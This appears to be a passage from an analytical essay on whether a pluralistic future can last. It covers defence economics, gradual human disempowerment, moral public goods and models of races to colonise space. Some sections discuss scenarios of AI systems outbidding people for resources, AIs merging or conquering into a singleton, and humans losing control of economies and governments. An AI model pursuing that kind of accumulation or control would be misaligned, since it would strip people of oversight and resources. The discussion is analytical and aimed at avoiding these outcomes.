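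Tomasik discusses a different reason for hope, which comes from Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people needs resources just as much as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. A far-sighted altruist will therefore save and expand first, then help people later. On this view, selection favours patience rather than selfishness, because patient investors get richer and people who care about the distant future do more to influence it.

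Tomasik thinks some altruism could plausibly survive this way, but he expects it to remain a minority concern. Egoists can be patient too, particularly if they expect to live for billions of years, and companies and armies already plan strategically. The altruist also has to start spending at some point. If she starts while the competition continues, she falls behind, but if she waits for it to end and it never does, she never helps anyone.

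### Defence as an alternative to winning

Assadi suggests that groups might compete hard for a while and turn to what they really value once their rivals could no longer threaten them. Strong defence could make that shift safe. But he adds that groups might have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and may not be willing to.

His historical example, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, shows that isolation can work well but can also end. After the British founded a settlement there in 1858, disease killed most of the Great Andamanese, whose numbers fell from several thousand to a few dozen. The Sentinelese, who live on a smaller island, still drive visitors away with arrows. But India could easily overwhelm them, and their safety now depends largely on an Indian law that forbids outsiders from approaching.

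In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He called this "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help the public to spot false claims. He argued that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to have freer institutions. He hopes that good defences would remove the need for the intensive policing that Bostrom described.

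How much defence a community needs depends on the size of the attacker. Suppose a rival spends 5 percent of its output on attacking a community. If the rival's output is *k* times the community's, and taking territory costs *m* times as much as holding it, the community has to spend 5*k*/*m* percent of its own output on defence.

| Rival's output, compared with the community's | Defence spending needed if attack and defence cost the same | If attack costs 3 times as much | If attack costs 30 times as much |
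|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 10 times | 50% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 100 times | impossible | impossible | 17% |
| 1,000 times | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A fixed advantage therefore protects the community only for a time if its rival keeps growing faster than it does. If the rival is ten times as large and its relative size grows by 1 percent a year, even a thirtyfold advantage stops being enough after about 400 years. To be safe for longer, the community needs defences that keep improving or a rival that stops growing. Nuclear weapons are an exception to the formula, because even a small arsenal can make an attacker lose more than the territory is worth.

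Defence is easy when attackers have to cross mountains or oceans, and when defenders can prove that their software has no exploitable flaws. It is hard when one successful attack is enough, as with a contagious pathogen, or when attackers can choose the weakest of many targets. A community that imports its food or chips can also be defeated without fighting if those imports are cut off. Millidge thinks computer security generally favours the defender, but suspects that a superintelligent attacker would be very good at breaking in.

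Private defences can also weaken shared ones. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse, Werner and colleagues (2026) studied problems in which people can contribute to a common solution, leave it to others, or pay to protect themselves. According to Scientific Frontline's *International study identifies ‘private solution trap’ in collective global challenges* (2026), private protection undermined funding for the common solution and left poorer people exposed. Defensive accelerationism could face the same problem. Open designs for vaccines or secure software protect everyone, but a rich country that has secured its own protection may stop paying for them.

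Strong defence would protect bad governments as well as good ones. Vietnam could not have removed the Khmer Rouge if Cambodia had been impossible to invade. The remaining hope for people under such a government would be to leave, but a ruler who can repel an invasion can probably also stop people from leaving.

### Secure holdings and unclaimed resources

Even perfect defence protects only what a community already has. Resources that nobody owns go to whoever claims them first, and a community that puts its effort into other things will claim fewer of them.

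The more resources there are left to claim, the smaller the share a slower-growing community ends up with. Suppose two communities start with one unit of resources each and use what they have to claim more. One puts everything into expansion and doubles its holdings every ten years, while the other devotes a little to the good life and doubles every eleven. If there are 100 units in total, the slower community ends up with about 41 percent of them. If there are a billion, it ends up with about 13 percent. Both keep everything they claimed, so defence doesn't affect the result.

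This matters fairly little on a planet where every region already has an owner, and strong defence could protect most of what people care about there. It matters far more if nearly everything is still unclaimed, as in space.

### Losing influence without a ruler

In the replies so far, the danger comes from outside a community. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their own economies and governments without an invasion, a coup or an AI that seeks power.

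Like Dafoe and Hadshar, they think that economies and states mostly serve people because they need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies have to employ people and please them. Voting and boycotts also help, but this dependence matters more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines even more necessary.

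Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people start with 95 percent of all spending, and their spending grows by 2 percent a year while spending directed by AI systems grows by 10 percent. After 39 years, people have twice as much to spend but only half of the total. After 78 years, they have nearly five times as much to spend but only 5 percent of the total. If land prices have risen in line with total spending, to about 89 times their original level, people can afford only about a twentieth of the land they once could.

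The usual protections of pluralism do little against unchecked selection. There is no would-be ruler for a coalition to oppose, and border defences cannot stop pressure from a country's own companies and ministries. People could move to a country that had kept human beings in charge, but that country would be at a disadvantage because it had.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of this kind leave out resistance: they include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. People interpret new technologies, argue about them and organise, sometimes before the technology arrives. He expects that the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, which would change the course of events in ways that can't be predicted from a smooth trend.

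This is a fair criticism, and the chief executives who called for a slower pace in September 2026 are some evidence for it. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. Voters in one country can also restrict AI at home, but if other countries carry on, only theirs bears the disadvantages of restraint. Effective resistance would have to happen in all the leading countries at about the same time, and pluralism has no ruler to arrange that. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would drift quietly into powerlessness, but a violent backlash is not a reassuring alternative.

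### Goods that separate owners underfund

Even if people keep control of their resources and each owner is perfectly secure, they could still use those resources in a way that nearly all of them regret. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a worked example of the public-good problem that Bostrom raised against relying on a free market. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

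In the example, ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars. Each can buy necessities (*x*), private projects that nobody else values (*y*), or a good that everyone values slightly, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. If *g* is the total that everyone spends on this shared good, each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

A person acting alone spends 400 dollars on necessities and the rest on a private project, because beyond 400 dollars the project does more for her. She spends nothing on the shared good, because a dollar spent on it is worth five billion times less to her than a dollar spent on the project. But if all ten billion people agree to pay together, the shared good receives ten billion dollars for each dollar she contributes. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project.

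| Who decides | Necessities | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion separate owners | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion owners who pay jointly | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The example counts equally against a dictator, who spends everything on himself, and against a world of fully independent owners. Forethought tentatively recommends distributing power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can collect taxes to fund goods that people vote for.

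The less people care about the shared good, the fewer blocs there can be if it is to be funded. In the example, joint payment is worthwhile only in groups of at least five billion. If the world divided into three equal blocs, none would fund the good without a treaty. But if people valued private projects only a million times as much as the shared good, the world could divide into a thousand blocs of ten million people and each would still be large enough to fund it. Pluralism among a few large democracies is therefore much easier to defend on these grounds than pluralism among millions of independent estates.

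Voluntary contracts may not solve the problem without a government. If everyone promises to pay on condition that everyone else does, the contract fails when one person refuses. With a million owners who are each 99.999 percent likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is about one in 22,000. If the contract needs only 90 percent of them, each can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Owners who can edit their own minds could also stop caring about the good it would fund, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

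Forethought is unsure how general these results are. If people devote a fixed share of their wealth to moral causes whatever those causes cost, as many seem to do today, coordination doesn't change how much they spend. If private pleasures lose their appeal quickly, a dictator may spend more on shared goods than many separate owners would, because satisfying one person's private wants takes less wealth than satisfying those of ten billion people. People might also agree to fund something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment. The argument is strongest if future people always want more of both private and shared goods, and nobody knows whether they will.

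### Whether pluralism lasts

Millidge thinks a balance among several AIs could last indefinitely, but in his talk he allows that the world may eventually become a singleton, because it would be unlikely to leave that state once it entered. Past empires stopped growing partly because rulers could not trust the people they sent out to govern, as when a pharaoh's general might try to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, so this limit on size might largely disappear. Minds might even merge, as single cells once joined to form animals.

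He thinks a merged mind would probably have better values than an AI that conquered everyone else, because it would have to offer its members something they could all accept. That is plausible for the first members, who can safely refuse, but much less so for the last, who may face a union that controls nearly everything and have to join on whatever terms they can get.

If pluralism does end this way, the world could suffer both dangers in turn. The winner would have the unchecked power of a singleton, and a long competition would already have shaped its values. An early singleton that people designed by agreement might be better, although creating it would give up the chance that the balance would have held.

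The balance is most likely to hold once growth has slowed. Powers that have reached the limits of their territory can no longer outgrow one another, and if their defences are good, each can devote as much as it likes to what it values. But they must first get through a period in which growth rates may differ enormously, and nobody yet knows whether new weapons will favour attack or defence.

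## Races to settle space

Growth rates matter most when competitors are claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Nearly all such resources are in space, and they are often called the cosmic commons. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars.

Many writers think settling space needs coordination more than any other kind of competition does. As far as we know, nobody lives around other stars, so whoever gets there first may be able to keep them. A probe is also very hard to stop once it has left. Suppose one leaves at 90 percent of the speed of light and the authorities find out ten years later. A radio message would take another 90 years to reach it, and its builders may have designed it to ignore messages. A ship chasing it at 99 percent of the speed of light would take 100 years to catch up.

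Forethought points out that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim so much of the solar system's energy that it would outgrow everyone else without fighting. Almost all resources lie beyond the solar system, so the way they are first divided could permanently decide who controls most of them.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of settler would end up leading an expansion through space. In his model, space is almost empty apart from "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Many break down or hit dust on the way. A seed that finds an unoccupied oasis keeps it, because Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce property rights ahead of settlers who travel at a large fraction of light speed.

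Each colony chooses how long to grow before it launches seeds and how far to send them. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, and can send them farther because it can lose more of them and still found a new colony. But waiting also lengthens each generation. If a colony waits *s* years and its seeds fly *x* light years at speed *v*, a generation lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, ignoring the time needed to stop. The line of colonies advances at a speed of *x*/*T*, and it survives only if each colony's seeds found at least one new colony on average.

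The table assumes, for illustration, that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that half of those remaining fail every ten light years. It shows the longest flight that one seed is likely to survive and the resulting speed of the frontier.

| What the colony does | Seeds | Length of flight | Time per generation | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches after 10 years | 16 | 40 light years | 90 years | 44.4% of light speed |
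| Launches after 20 years | 1,024 | 100 light years | 220 years | 45.5% |
| Launches after 40 years | 8,192 | 130 light years | 300 years | 43.3% |
| Launches after 20 years, but spends half its resources on other things | 512 | 90 light years | 200 years | 45.0% |

The settlers in the last row devote half their resources to activities such as music and parenting, which slows them by only 1 percent. But after a million years they are about 4,500 light years behind, and the settlers who put everything into seeds have taken the best oases. The race uses up resources because even a huge sacrifice for a tiny gain in speed eventually gives settlers an advantage at the frontier.

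Competition can produce this outcome even if no settler wants it. If several seeds from each colony regularly survived, some line of colonies could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther, even though it would lose more seeds. So at the leading edge only one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches. Settlers would also put far more resources into tougher seeds. If half the seeds failed every 20 light years instead of every ten, a colony would need to launch only 32 seeds, rather than 1,024, for one to survive a flight of 100 light years on average. It would therefore be willing to put up to 32 times as many resources into each seed.

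Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth, and those who fall behind chase the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. But they leave resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's mass and light. He suggested that a wave of settlers could have passed our solar system long ago without leaving obvious traces.

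The model holds only if settlers differ in what they want or how they behave and are free to act on those differences. Technology must also have stopped improving, and the expansion must have gone on long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson did not estimate what share of all resources the race would destroy, so the word "burning" in his title suggests more than he showed.

### Life at the frontier and behind it

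A decade later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how some of our descendants might live in a million years. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of those descendants. Settlers at the frontier would live as hard a life as most wild animals, with almost nothing to spare for luxuries. Hanson neither recommended this future nor warned against it. He thought the settlers could still find value and happiness in their lives, but his model concerns only how they spread, so it would work equally well if they were not conscious.

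Hanson also changed his account of the regions that the frontier leaves behind. In the earlier model they stay nearly empty. In the later one, a few settlers might drop out of the race and stay, which would take very little away from the frontier. Even if they stayed at only a few oases, they could eventually fill the whole region, and they could hold it because conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than it is worth. What happened in most of settled space would then depend on which frontier settlers had left people behind and what those people wanted. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson thought the aims of those who stayed might be fairly arbitrary.

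According to Hanson, coordination becomes crucial when competitive settlement is first possible. As long as the economy near the Earth is growing and improving quickly, later, richer expeditions can overrun people who left without permission. Once growth slows, a head start is harder to overcome. When enough settlers with different aims are far away and still moving fast, no threat or reward from home can affect what they do.

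### What speed costs

Physics limits how much energy a race for speed can use. An object with rest energy *mc*² needs kinetic energy of (*γ* − 1)*mc*² to reach speed *v*, where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This energy rises without limit as *v* approaches the speed of light, *c*, while the journey time saved by going even faster shrinks toward zero.

| Speed, compared with light | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of rest energy | Time to travel 1,000 light years | Time saved over the row above |
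|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 2,000 years | |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111 years | 889 years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010 years | 101 years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1,001 years | 9 years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 1,000.1 years | 11 months |

Going from 90 to 99 percent of light speed takes about 4.7 times as much energy and saves 101 years. A probe needs more energy if it has to carry fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, it must start with 4.4 times the mass it delivers if it is launched at 90 percent of light speed, and 14 times at 99 percent, so arriving 101 years sooner takes about 15 times as much energy.

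In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how fast a civilisation could launch probes if it could turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they leave with a Lorentz factor of *γ* = 1/*f*. Splitting the mass equally gives 87 percent of the speed of light. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96 percent of the speed of light to each of the roughly 10²² stars that can ever be reached from here.

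Sandberg also considered much higher speeds. Reaching *γ* = 100 million would take about a hundred million times the energy needed for *γ* = 2, though dust and gas would destroy or melt most probes long before they got that fast. If one solar system is enough for *γ* = 2, then *γ* = 100 million would use up about one in every hundred trillion reachable stars. He concluded that a race for speed would leave nearly everything intact.

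Rivals could still waste a great deal in other ways. In Sandberg's analysis, the richer of two groups normally wins by sending equally heavy probes to the same places faster. The poorer group might concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one could do the same if it found out, so both would have reasons to act secretly. Once both groups' probes were flying at the highest speed they could survive, each extra probe would add another chance of winning, and a group could spend any amount on more probes.

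Economists have a simple model of such contests, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two sides compete for a galaxy of value *V*, and one spends *a* and the other *b*, the first gains *V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a* on average. Each does best to spend *V*/4 when the other does too, so together they spend half the galaxy's value. Ten equal rivals would together spend 90 percent of it. This assumes that the rivals already have that much to spend, and that sending more probes improves their odds by that much, which it might not if the first to arrive could easily fight off the rest.

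The amount wasted also depends on how quickly settlers can use up a star. If they can only collect its light, even a colony that spends a thousand years' worth on probes uses about a ten-millionth of what a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime. If they can convert the star's mass into energy quickly, as Sandberg assumed, a desperate colony could burn nearly all of it. So there is a good argument that competing on speed alone would waste little, but there is no comparable argument about competing on numbers.

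Sandberg did not think settlement could safely proceed without rules. Computation takes less energy in a colder universe, so the same resources may support far more of it in the distant future. He estimated that using them too early could reduce the amount of computation by a factor of 10³⁰. Rivalry that made owners afraid to wait could therefore be extremely wasteful, even if launching the probes took very few resources.

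### Whether selection has enough time

Hanson's settlers make many short hops, and selection can act at each one. Sandberg contrasts this with probes that fly directly to distant stars and galaxies, so that the whole expansion takes only a few generations. Suppose the number of settlers who care only about expansion grows by 1 percent relative to everyone else in each generation. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations, and the expansionists' relative numbers grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. In hops of 5,000 light years, the crossing takes 20 generations, and their relative numbers grow by only 22 percent.

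Settlers with good values might not be slower than their rivals. A probe that can build a colony has to carry a vast store of designs and star maps, and instructions to create worthwhile lives after the race would add almost nothing to it. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

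Unlike competition on Earth, which might go on forever, the race to settle space has an end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond about 15 billion light years are already out of reach. Altruists could therefore put off helping people and compete as hard as anyone until every reachable galaxy had an owner, then spend their resources on what they valued.

Settlers would need to stay patient for billions of years, and their machines would have to keep the same instructions throughout, which error correction makes plausible. But reliable copying preserves whatever variety exists at the start. If settlers with good values make up 30 percent of the first wave, they may end up with roughly 30 percent of everything, and if they miss the first wave, they may get nothing. Reliable copying therefore makes selection during the journey less worrying, but makes it more important who leaves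 first.

Selection for speed also acts mainly at the frontier. Nearly all of settled space eventually lies behind the frontier, where settlers who last a long time and use materials efficiently have the advantage. The people there would still descend from frontier settlers and might keep their ancestors' habits. But if values rarely change, selection has little new variation to work on, and the frontier may never become much more ruthless than its founders. If values change easily, the descendants who settle down can change too.

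### Whether distance protects what settlers hold

An attacker has to send machines across light years, while a defender can use the resources of a whole star. Sandberg adds that an owner about to lose could burn everything and leave the invader with a net loss, so invasion makes sense only for someone who wants more than resources. If this is right, a slow and contented community could keep its own stars even next to much larger neighbours.

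The main doubt concerns weapons that destroy without conquering. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might be practical. A ship can dodge them by moving unpredictably, but a huge structure built to collect a star's light probably cannot. A community might then have to give up its most efficient structures or depend on threats of retaliation. If anyone could set off a process that destroys whole regions of space, no local defence would help.

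Easy defence would also make first arrival matter more, and it would protect a tyrant's claims as well as a democracy's. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are very easy to defend, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on who owned them first.

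### Policing settlers or dividing space first

An authority that tried to govern space from Earth would always act late. If settlers 1,000 light years away broke the rules, the news would take 1,000 years to arrive, and ships sent at 99 percent of light speed would need another 1,010 years to get there. Violators who doubled their holdings every ten years could run out of material long before the news reached Earth.

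The authority could avoid the delay by putting an AI enforcer on every probe. These enforcers would follow the same constitution but act without orders from home. Distance would then limit tyranny as well as enforcement, since someone who captured one region could not quickly take over the rest. But the enforcers could not easily consult one another about new cases, and any flaw in their shared design would be present on every probe.

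The alternative is a single agreement, before anyone leaves, about who may settle what. Each party would send probes only to its own share. If stars are easy to defend, the owners could then protect themselves without a common ruler. This needs a powerful arrangement only until departure, not for billions of years afterwards, which makes it one of the more promising ways to limit both dangers. Sandberg also stresses that good rules have to be in place before the settlers lose contact, because nobody can enforce coordination across such distances.

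Someone would still have to stop parties from sending probes to one another's shares. Forethought suggests that countries could enforce a treaty by building it into all their military and police AI systems, if each could verify that the others had done so. The same could apply to the systems on board probes. The agreement would also have to cover everyone who could launch a probe, which might soon be a great many people. Launching a 30-gram payload, one of the sizes Sandberg mentions, at 90 percent of light speed with enough fuel to stop takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a quarter of an hour, if none is wasted. An economy that captured all of the Sun's light would collect that much in less than a ten-billionth of a second.

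One illegal launch might not ruin everything, however, because a richer authority could send faster probes to overtake it. Suppose a probe leaves at 90 percent of light speed and the authority sends its own ten years later at 99 percent. The illegal probe arrives first only at stars within about 99 light years. At 1,000 light years, the authority's probes arrive 91 years ahead of it. This works best while the authority is much richer than the violator and has a faster design. If the illegal probe already flies as fast as any probe can, nobody can overtake it.

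A division made in advance is also hard to correct. MacAskill's essay for Forethought lists some of the questions it would have to settle. It is unclear whether equal shares should extend to future people and digital people, and some people have no wish to own a distant star. The parties would have to decide which stars belong to individuals and which to everyone together, how many to leave untouched, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. MacAskill says he doesn't have good answers. He expects that without an agreement the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs resources first holds them indefinitely.

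### Delay and the limits of space law

When nobody knows how to divide space well, waiting is a sensible policy, and it loses little. Each year of delay reduces the distance settlers can ever reach by about one light year. That distance is about 15 billion light years, so a delay of a thousand years loses roughly one part in five million of the reachable volume. Settlers who wait might even arrive sooner if they can travel faster as a result. By Sandberg's calculation, on a journey of a billion light years, a year's wait is worthwhile if it increases their speed by about a billionth of the speed of light.

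Rivals who expect better technology may choose to wait. But a weaker group that would lose an open race later has a reason to leave early and in secret. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it arrives in 214 by first gathering resources from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, and it lost because it didn't know what its rival was planning. A pause therefore needs monitoring, so that each group can see what its rivals are planning.

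The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory on the Moon or any other celestial body, and makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. But no agency enforces the treaty, and members can leave on a year's notice. It also leaves unclear what private companies may own. Since 2015 American law has let citizens keep the resources they extract in space, which the United States considers compatible with the treaty. Forethought remarks that the treaty's phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" mentions nearly everything in the solar system only as an afterthought. The drafters were thinking about bases and territorial claims, because machines that could replicate themselves using material from asteroids were not a practical concern in 1967.

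MacAskill would prefer to delay large-scale use of space resources. Governments could ban some uses, require international approval for them or agree on temporary norms. They could also agree now on rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. He suggests such a clause could probably pass without much opposition because no government or company is planning such a journey.

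Forethought expects only a few years between leaders realising that widespread settlement is near and its start. A rule against early launches that required no sacrifice when leaders agreed to it may not survive once breaking it could gain someone a galaxy. The rule could still give negotiators a starting point, and it would make an early launch a clear violation instead of a bold commercial venture.

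### Rivals from elsewhere

Even a perfect agreement among humans would not bind other civilisations. In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues argued that other civilisations are probably already expanding through space and that we will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. By then each would control about 100,000 to 10 million galaxies. Their main evidence is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early, since many stars will last for trillions of years. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, that would explain our early appearance, because new civilisations would have no room to appear later.

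This argument is weaker than it looks. If such civilisations will fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to one and live much later than we do. Our early date then looks surprising again, which counts against the theory. The civilisations that spread farthest may also be hard to see. Enormous structures around stars could show others where the resources are and make their builders look like a threat. A civilisation that wanted to keep expanding after it met others might therefore do better to stay inconspicuous and share space with them.

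Nobody knows how common aliens are. Forethought estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that they would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out. If aliens exist within reach, a singleton that began on Earth could control selection only among its own settlers. As Finnveden observed, competition would resume wherever two civilisations met. A singleton that banned settlement forever would leave the surrounding galaxies to any aliens who came to settle them.

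Competition with aliens is a poor reason to settle space quickly. Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding now at nearly the speed of light. If we expand at the same speed but first spend a thousand years negotiating the terms of settlement, the border between us will be about 500 light years closer to us than if we had started now, and we will lose a few millionths of our territory.
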